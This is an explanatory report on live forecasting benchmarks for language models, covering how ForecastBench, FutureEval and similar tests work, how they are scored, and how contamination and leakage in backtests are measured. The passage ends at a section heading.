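# Can evaluations built on not-yet-resolved real events escape contamination and gaming?

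## Why test models on events that have not happened yet

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on enormous quantities of text. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning that someone writes the questions and correct answers once and researchers give the same test to every model released afterwards. A live evaluation instead uses questions about real events whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as an election or next month's inflation figure, and the organisers score the answers once the outcome is known. Live evaluations are slower and harder to run than fixed tests, and the case for them rests on the problems that fixed tests develop as they age.

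### How a fixed test wears out

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, which also contains benchmarks. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test answers or information that gives them away. One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects, so the programmer's fix was already public when the test appeared.

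OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns each to find out what they remembered. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification code. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for them. The experiment shows that some of the answers got into training, but not how many points they added to the models' scores.

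There is better evidence that such exposure matters. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deliberately added benchmark items to the training data, and concludes that models memorise the items and use them.

A test can also stop being useful because of saturation, which means that the best models all do about equally well on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best scores on a benchmark with the gap that chance alone would produce. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks examined. It can happen without cheating, and it is sometimes good news because the models have learned the task. But buyers and regulators can no longer use a saturated test to tell which model is better.

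Benchmarks can saturate quickly. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. Keeping the questions secret may not help much. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, too few to settle the matter.

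Gaming is the remaining problem. Developers can tune a model to a test, or choose which results to show, without making the model any better at what the test is meant to measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. It found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of 27 probably owes a good deal to it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

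Fresh questions alone do not prevent gaming. Visitors to Arena ask new questions every day, so no model could have memorised the answers, but companies could still train for the kind of question that visitors tend to ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

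### Asking before the answer exists

The proposed remedy for contamination is to ask questions before their answers exist. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, pointed out that when a model answers an ordinary exam question correctly, it is unclear whether it worked out the answer or had it in its training data. Forecasting removes this doubt because text written before an event cannot report its outcome. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built a continuously refreshed benchmark on this principle and state that its outcomes cannot leak into any training data "by construction".

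However, people use the word "live" for at least three kinds of fresh test, which give different amounts of protection.

A clear example from Karger and colleagues is the question "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" As of December 2026, no document contains the answer. A model's training data may well contain polls, past results and other people's forecasts, but that isn't a flaw in the test, because a human forecaster would use the same material.

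In other tests, the answer already exists but the organisers keep it secret. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten mathematics research questions that they had solved but not published, and kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026. This protection depends on how well the secret is kept. For a second round that spring, the organisers asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless an arrangement prevented the provider from keeping the data.

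An unpublished problem can still resemble something in a model's training data. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, and for seven of them at least one system produced an acceptable proof. Three systems solved one of those seven by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. The organisers had screened the candidate problems for such overlap beforehand and discarded two. Mathematicians adapt published proofs all the time, so this is not contamination in the crude sense, but the problem was less novel than "unpublished" might suggest.

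A weaker kind of test uses answers that became public only recently, such as those to last month's programming problems. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench both work this way. LiveCodeBench's full title includes the words "contamination free", while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes LiveBench more cautiously as contamination-limited. The protection depends on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. If the problems appeared after that date, the model has presumably not seen them. But Karger and colleagues note that published cutoffs are usually estimates, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. The protection is also temporary, because last month's problems may be in the training data for next year's model.

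The terms are clearer if "live evaluation" means only a test whose questions have no known answer when the model responds, and "rolling benchmark" means a test that keeps adding newly published tasks. A hidden-answer test such as First Proof is neither. Its questions are new to the public, but someone already knows the answers and must keep them secret for the test to work.

### How to score a forecast

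Since nobody can be certain about the future, most live evaluations ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On 12 December 2023, someone asks a model whose training data ends on 30 November 2023 whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The model gives a probability, and on 14 March 2024 the answer turns out to be yes. Forecasters call this last step resolution, which means ruling on how a question turned out, using a rule and a source that the organisers fixed in advance.

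The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For one question, with *f* as the forecast and *o* as the outcome, it is

(*f* − *o*)²

Suppose a model assigns an event a 70% probability. If the event happens, the forecast is off by 0.3, and the score is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the forecast is off by 0.7, and the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

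The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If it believes the chance is *p* but reports *f*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², so reporting anything other than *p* makes the expected score worse.

Some sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose organisers penalised forecasters by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap used in the Brier score. A forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%.

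A Brier score is hard to read on its own, because it is in squared units. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index to deal with this:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this scale, 100 is perfect, always answering 50% scores 50, and the 0.09 from the example above becomes 70. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly, though it looks like one. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side of 50% every time but would have an index of only 51.

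ForecastBench first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index amounts to the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. The practical effect seems small, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before converting them, so models rank in the same order on either measure.

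Interpreting these scores also requires the base rate, which is the share of similar questions that turn out "yes". If one in ten does, a forecaster who knows nothing else and always answers 10% can expect a Brier score of 0.09, the same as in the example of the 70% forecast for an event that happened. A low score may therefore reflect insight into particular events, or only a set of questions that mostly have the same answer.

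### From Autocast to refreshed benchmarks

Researchers tested language models' forecasts on past events before they tested them on events that had not happened yet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. The test questions were about events that had already happened. To recreate what was known beforehand, the researchers let a model read only news articles published before the outcome. A test that poses questions as of a past date in this way is called a backtest. The best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the combined judgment of the human forecasters.

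Zou and colleagues recognized that a model trained on later text could answer by remembering what happened. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up study on the same questions, already left out newer models because their training data might include the outcomes. The test still worked for older models, but not for the newer ones people most wanted to know about.

Schoenegger and Park tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on questions whose outcomes were still unknown by entering it in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the median of the human forecasters. Its performance was not significantly different from answering 50% to every question. The sample was small and GPT-4 had to rely on the background text that came with each question, so the result is weak evidence about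 how well a better-equipped system would have done.

A single tournament also goes out of date, since it doesn't test later models. In 2024, organisers began to run such tests continuously. ForecastBench releases new question sets every two weeks, and Metaculus runs a recurring series for AI systems. These tests were needed because several groups announced during 2024 that their systems forecast about as well as the best humans, and critics then found flaws in this work. Lee and colleagues describe those flaws: samples too small to support the conclusion, questions that had resolved before the model's training cutoff, and web searches that returned articles written after the event.

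Scores on the refreshed tests have since risen a lot. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, notes that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024.

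How much such a result shows depends on the test. Karger and colleagues argue that asking about the future eliminates concerns about contamination. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write only that live benchmarks reduce the risk. Neither statement covers gaming, which occurred at Chatbot Arena despite its daily supply of new questions. Can an evaluation built on real events that have not yet resolved escape both contamination and gaming?

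## How a live forecasting benchmark runs, from question to score

ForecastBench is the easiest live evaluation to follow from question to score because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the benchmark's code, its questions and the forecasts it receives. Several of its rules exist to make gaming harder, and some have changed since the first version in 2024.

### Building a question set

Every night an automated system adds questions from nine sources to ForecastBench's question bank. Four of the sources are websites where people make forecasts: Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. Karger and colleagues call questions from these four sites market questions, and favour the actively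 traded ones because they tend to be better.

The other five sources are collections of data: ACLED for conflict and protest around the world, FRED and DBnomics for economic figures, Yahoo Finance for market prices, and Wikipedia. Software writes "dataset questions" from them by filling in a fixed template. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% above this month's figure by a given date.

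The bank described by Karger and colleagues held 6,435 such questions, half of them from ACLED. A language model sorts the questions by subject and removes the poor ones. The system then takes an equal number from each source and spreads them across subjects, because a purely random draw would tilt the test heavily toward conflict and protest. The organisers therefore choose the mix of topics, and that mix affects the scores.

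Suppose the system draws the Niger question for the round due on 9 November 2025, when ForecastBench had just opened to public submissions. The system builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due, here on 30 October (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). Karger and colleagues introduced this gap to leave time to survey human forecasters on some of the same questions. On the day it builds the set, the system also records the price of each market question, called the freeze value, which forecasters can see.

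AI teams get much less time than that. ForecastBench publishes the questions at midnight UTC on the due date, and teams must upload their forecasts by 23:59:59 the same day. Karger and colleagues chose the short window to make the test harder to game. They also made each set 1,000 questions long so that answering by hand would be impractical.

Rounds now contain 500 questions, 250 market and 250 dataset. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts. In the original design, for example, a team forecasting protests in Niger had to give separate probabilities for 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and for three, five and ten years. Each market question requires one forecast, so a full entry can run to 2,250 probabilities, which still leaves a person working around the clock less than 40 seconds for each.

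### Submitting and resolving forecasts

To enter, a team emails the institute, receives a private online folder, and writes a program that reads the question file and produces forecasts. Bastani and colleagues allow any method based on a language model, including extra training, web search and combinations of models. Entrants do not have to publish their code, so outsiders may not know how a high-ranking system works or whether it used the market prices.

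The institute publishes each team's forecasts a day after submission, creating a public record before most of the outcomes are known. Different questions then resolve at different times. The first Niger forecast, for 7 days ahead, comes due on 16 November 2025, and the system checks it against ACLED's figures. The last comes due in November 2035. Because database figures can be corrected, Karger and colleagues resolve dataset questions using the latest available value, so a later revision could in principle turn a "yes" into a "no".

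A market question resolves when the website it came from rules on the outcome. Until then, the original design provisionally scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model forecasts 30% and the crowd forecast is 40%, the provisional score is 0.01. If the event then happens, the final score is 0.49. Karger and colleagues justify the provisional score by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. This seems reasonable on average, but until the question resolves, a forecaster who is right to disagree with the crowd gets a worse score than one who agrees with it.

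### What happens to missing forecasts

A system could improve its average by answering only easy questions, so the organisers need a rule for missing forecasts. At first, ForecastBench filled them in with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd's forecast on the due date on market questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the market rule might seem too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to teams that copied prices from the market websites. However, the rule also let a team match the crowd on market questions by leaving them all blank.

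The current rule is stricter. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that ForecastBench fills any gaps with a forecast of 50%. A blank therefore gets a Brier score of 0.25. An honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that, so a forecaster can't expect to gain from leaving a question blank. However, a few blanks worsen the overall score only slightly. If a model averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and leaves 5% blank, its overall Brier score is 0.1075.

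### From early results to the main ranking

A system enters ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It enters the main ranking, called the tournament leaderboard, after 50 days.

The preliminary leaderboard leaves out market questions. This matters because AI systems have generally compared better with humans on dataset questions, where looking up figures and base rates helps a lot. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, while the institute reported only likely parity on the tournament leaderboard. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, had already objected to people citing the preliminary results as evidence of parity.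 It noted that in April the superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the preliminary leaderboard is correct.

The 50-day wait is a compromise between speed and stability. Dominus reports that the institute chose it after studying how much the rankings move as more questions resolve. Market rankings had mostly levelled off by then, though only around 70% of the top quarter stayed there. A system also enters the main ranking before anyone can check its longer forecasts. For the Niger question, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due by day 50.

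The overall score is the average of a system's market score and its dataset score, both expressed on the Brier Index and adjusted for question difficulty. The two scores count equally even when one is based on far fewer questions. As of August 2026, the superforecasters' score came from 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

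ForecastBench also has a baseline leaderboard, which measures models without tools, additional software or the freeze value. This makes it more useful for comparing different companies' models. Teams can add whatever they like on the tournament leaderboard, so it better shows how well the best available system forecasts. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

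In July 2026 the institute announced three changes for the fall: a new round of superforecaster predictions, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. A quantile question asks for points on a range instead of a single probability, such as the inflation figure that the forecaster thinks has a 10% chance of being too high. The institute does not seem to have announced that any of them had taken effect by early December. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a 19 November blog post that draws on conversations with people at the institute, still relies on the July results. The human scores on the leaderboard therefore probably still date from 2024.

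### FutureEval and its professional forecasters

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI systems since July 2024 and grouped them under the name FutureEval in February 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the benchmark as a model leaderboard, tournaments for bots, and human forecasts for comparison. A bot here is a program that reads a question, usually does some research, calls one or more language models and submits a forecast without human help.

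Metaculus runs its main tournament three times a year. Each season has $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and others taken from the public Metaculus website. Developers can join at any time and improve their bots during the season. Metaculus also runs a smaller contest, MiniBench, which has about 60 questions and restarts every two weeks. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions, which makes the contest faster but, Metaculus expects, slightly noisier.

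Bots have little time to answer. In the first tournament, in 2024, Metaculus (2024) kept every question open for 24 hours. By spring 2026, it was releasing a question every two hours, day and night, and closing each one after an hour and a half. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Just over half of the questions were yes-or-no, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297.

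Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, answered a random sample of the same questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Bots answered in the last hour and a half, so both groups had access to roughly the same news when the question closed. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts hidden throughout so that a bot could not match their scores by copying them.

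In FutureEval, humans and bots forecast the same events at the same time. This avoids a weakness of ForecastBench, where the superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and most AI systems answered different ones later. But professional forecasters are expensive, and 99 questions is a small sample.

To choose which bots to compare with the professionals, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions the professionals did not answer and takes the top ten. If it ranked them on the shared questions, it would partly be picking bots that had been lucky on those questions, and the bot team would look better than it was. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

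It then compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. For each question, this is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score about −13. If it doesn't, the bots had put 30% on the correct outcome and the professionals only 20%, so the bots score about +41. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes confident mistakes expensive. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the bot team averaged −0.26 per question, far too small a gap to distinguish from a tie.

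Metaculus ranks individual bots by a peer score, which compares each bot's forecast with everyone else's on the same question, with zero as the average. It adds these scores up over the season instead of averaging them, so that a bot can't reach the top by getting lucky on a few questions and skipping the rest. A skipped question adds nothing to the total, whereas ForecastBench would enter a forecast of 50%.

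### House bots with a common prompt

A bot's result depends on its language model and on what its developer has built around it. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus enters its own house bots, 65 of them in spring 2026. Nearly all differ only in the model they use. Each searches the internet, puts the results into the same prompt of about 30 lines, runs its model five times and submits a combination of the forecasts. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question might turn out "yes" or "no". Metaculus keeps the house bots unchanged during the season, though outside developers may change theirs.

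Eleven of the house bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. Metaculus found no clear winner among the search providers.

Using a common prompt makes the comparison between models fairer, though Metaculus notes that the prompt may suit some models better than others. The results also understate what a model can do in a well-built system, and the gap has grown. The best house bot came second out of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 the best one, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. A model's rank among the house bots is therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest systems forecast, as ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard would be.

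A season's full results can take months to arrive. The spring tournament ended on 15 April 2026, and Metaculus expected most questions to resolve by 8 May and some to take until the end of the month. It published its full comparison with the professionals, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), on 2 September.

### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX is built for agents, which are AI systems that can search the web and use other tools over many steps. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FutureX* and tested 25 models and agents. Software gathers new questions every day and later collects the answers, and the benchmark runs on a weekly cycle. Its questions fall into four levels of difficulty, which make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score, from easiest to hardest, so the ranking mostly reflects the harder questions. An agent that answered everything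 correctly on the two easier levels and nothing correctly on the other two would score 30 out of 100.

The August 2026 questions in *Futurex Online* vary widely in difficulty. One, apparently from the easiest level, was whether the chipmaker Analog Devices would report quarterly earnings of at least $3.00 a share. Another, apparently from the hardest, was the exact number of diabetes-treatment items in England's prescribing statistics for 2025/26. A forecaster guessing at random would get the first right half the time but would have almost no chance of getting the second.

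Both questions concern periods that had already ended, so the company and the health service probably had most of the relevant data before they published it. In that respect, the answers are more like First Proof's unpublished solutions than like the result of the 2028 election.

Prophet Arena takes its questions from events on live prediction markets. It splits forecasting into stages: choosing the event, gathering news and market data about it, producing a probability and checking the outcome. The organisers gather the material and give every model the same set, so two models' forecasts can't differ because one of them found a better article. The drawback is that Prophet Arena doesn't test how well a model finds information for itself, which is a large part of what FutureX measures.

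The table compares the main rules of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Who answers | Help allowed | Time to a score | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Four forecasting and market sites; five data sources | AI systems; superforecasters in 2024 | Any on the tournament leaderboard; no tools on the baseline one | About 10 days (preliminary); 50 days (main) | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |
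| FutureEval tournaments | Metaculus's site and specially written questions | Outside bots and house bots; ten professionals on a subset | Any for outside bots; common prompt and search for most house bots | Two weeks (MiniBench); several months (main season) | Peer score among bots; head-to-head score against professionals |
| FutureX | Upcoming events that software collects daily | Models and agents | Web search and other tools | About a week | Four levels, weighted 10/20/30/40% |
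| Prophet Arena | Live prediction markets | Language models | News and market data from the organisers | When the market settles | Brier score; return on simulated bets |

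## What an undecided outcome keeps out of the training data

The main argument for live evaluation is that text written before an event cannot report its outcome. If organisers record a model's forecast in May for an election in June, nobody has to inspect the training data or trust the developer to know that the model had not memorised the result. The organisers only need a reliable record of when the model answered. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live evaluation the gold standard for testing a forecaster, though they consider it too slow for people who want to compare new models quickly.

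The argument also covers indirect contamination. Suppose a tester asks a model today whether a certain country would enter a recession by the end of 2023. That question may not be in the model's training data, but if the data runs into 2024, it probably includes reports of the layoffs and interest-rate cuts that followed. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that later events shape both the answer and what people write afterwards, so searching the training data for the question would miss the problem. While the outcome is undecided, neither the answer nor that later text exists.

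Testers can get some of the same protection by using questions that have already resolved, provided they resolved after the model's training cutoff. The model must then be frozen, meaning that its developer has not trained it on anything newer and it cannot search the web. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested three models on 827 such questions from ForecastBench. They split each model's written reasoning into single claims, looked up when the public could first have known each one, and weighted the claims by how much they moved the forecast. Without web search, claims from after the forecast date made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the weighted reasoning, apparently because the models sometimes invented events with later dates. On older questions, which had resolved before the cutoffs, the share was 1.0% to 5.2%. (Web search with a date filter raised it to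 17% or more on the newer questions, but that is a fault of dated search and not of memory.)

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Researchers often run a backtest instead and check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on events before its training cutoff with its scores on later events. If the model did better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembered some outcomes, and if the scores are about equal, they treat the backtest as clean. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, call this kind of check "now standard".

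Li and colleagues' results show how hard it is to interpret a comparison between older and newer questions. They gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, with no background material, and compared scores on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with scores on those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. Four Claude models had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier questions and 0.183 to 0.192 on the later ones. Li and colleagues saw no sharp sign of memorisation, since memory should have made the earlier scores better. But two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved by similar amounts, from 0.264 to 0.234 and from 0.231 to 0.210. According to the paper, both groups of questions came after the Qwen models' cutoff, so memory could not explain their improvement. The later questions were probably easier, which could have hidden an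 effect of memory in the Claude scores.

The check can also overstate contamination. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from Manifold. The large commercial models' advantage over small ones was 35.8%, but it fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Douven attributes the drop to contamination, which may well account for much of it. However, the small models' training data ended between March 2023 and September 2024, and the large models' data ended between September 2024 and August 2025. On a question from spring 2025, some of the large models could have read the outcome, but they could also have read more of the news leading up to it than the small models had, which is a legitimate advantage.

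### Why scores alone cannot settle it

Zhang and Stadie show that this difficulty is general. They divide a backtest score into three parts. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage of having read about the period shortly before an event, and it fades as events get further from the training cutoff. Leakage, in their usage, is memory of the outcome. Recency and leakage both tend to help more on older questions than on newer ones, so a fall in the score after the cutoff could come from either.

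To see how much recency matters, one study ran the usual comparison of earlier and later questions where leakage was impossible. For each of five leading models, it used only ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff. It split these questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd forecast's on each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have read this as contamination, although none of the models could have memorised the outcomes.

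The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period of questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, all five gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap therefore depended mostly on the length of the test period. This also makes it unlikely that the other four models were trained on later data than their developers stated.

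A larger sample would not solve the problem. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff, and let *m*₀ be the score it would have had on them using only legitimate knowledge. The inflation, *B*, is the amount by which leakage improved the score:

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*

The tester can measure *m* but not *m*₀. After the cutoff there is no leakage and the two are equal, but this doesn't reveal what *m*₀ was before the cutoff, because recency could have changed it by any amount. Since a Brier score cannot be worse than 1, and assuming that leakage doesn't make forecasts worse on average, the scores establish only that

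0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*

Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this interval is consistent with the same set of forecasts and outcomes. If a model averages 0.15 before its cutoff, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but would not narrow the interval.

The upper end is unrealistic, because a model can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Even if the tester assumes that the model would have done at least that well without leakage, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.10. The Claude models in Li and colleagues' study beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033, so a modest amount of leakage could account for their advantage.

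### How much a partial memory is worth

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast part of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If *h* is the honest forecast, *o* the outcome and *w* the fraction of the distance moved, the new forecast is

*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*

The remaining error, *f* − *o*, is then (1 − *w*)(*h* − *o*). Squaring it gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, where *b*₀ is the Brier score of the honest forecast. Leakage has therefore improved the score by

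*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀·*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.6² = 0.36. With *w* = 0.5, the leaked information moves the forecast halfway to 100%, from 40% to 70%, and the score becomes 0.09. This improvement of 0.27 is 75% of the 0.36 that the model would have gained by remembering the outcome perfectly. Even with *w* = 0.3, it gets 51% of the full gain.

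The formula also implies that leakage matters most when the outcome was surprising. If the model would have given a 90% chance to an event that happened, even without the leak, its Brier score would already have been 0.01, leaving little room for improvement. An average contamination rate for a whole test can therefore mislead, because a few surprising and widely reported events may account for most of the inflation.

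Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately contaminating a model. They trained a Qwen model twice on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, once with the outcomes included and once with them removed. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of it improved the score by 0.063. With 64 copies, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the information in its training documents. The experiment used only one base model, so the amounts may differ for other models.

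### Two ways to repair a backtest

The interval result assumes that the tester has only the forecasts and outcomes. Zhang and Stadie show that some outside information can narrow the interval.

One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's scores on events just before and just after the exact date of its training cutoff. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so without leakage the two scores should be close. Memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening of the score at that date indicates leakage. In the experiment with the two copies, the contaminated copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean one.

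However, the jump overstated the damage, because the true average improvement per question was 0.024. In the training documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", and the contaminated copy had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This worsened its scores on later questions, where "yes" was more common, and widened the gap. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff and needs an accurate cutoff date.

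The other approach compares the model with a clean control, a second model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes. If the suspect model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 after its cutoff and the control's worsens by 0.03 on the same questions, the estimated inflation is 0.02. Recency must affect both models in the same way, but they need not be equally good. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the control for five newer models, they found no significant leakage. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead for one of the comparisons, the estimate rose to 0.055, probably because a model that weak makes little use of recent news.

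The tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, so these findings don't show that the models are free of leakage. The methods did detect leakage that other researchers had already documented on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both showed a jump at their own cutoffs.

Zhang and Stadie also found one new case. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts on past questions with forecasts that related OpenAI models had submitted live to ForecastBench, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not significant. The live forecasts were a useful reference because they were certain to be free of contamination, so researchers can use ForecastBench's archive to check backtests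 of later models.

### Contaminated material without a drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that a small change in the wording of a test can remove the drop in scores after the training cutoff. They had a language model write 1,643 mathematics and physics questions based on research papers that had appeared online over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, although a drop had seemed likely because developers commonly include such papers in training data.

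The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, and most of the models they tested showed a drop. On one set of papers, it was between 3.5 and 5.3 points. They got a similar result with LiveCodeBench. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems, but the drop disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions.

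The researchers also tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on questions about 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions that a language model had written. The model was trained on the papers in both cases, but rewriting seems to have made it harder for the model to connect a question with its source paper.

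The absence of a drop could have two explanations. The rewritten questions may be fairer because the model's memory of the papers no longer helps it much, which corresponds to a lower *w* in Zhang and Stadie's formula. But the researchers acknowledge that the papers may also have become easier over time, which would hide a benefit from memory. They warn against treating the absence of a drop as proof that there was no contamination.

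### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

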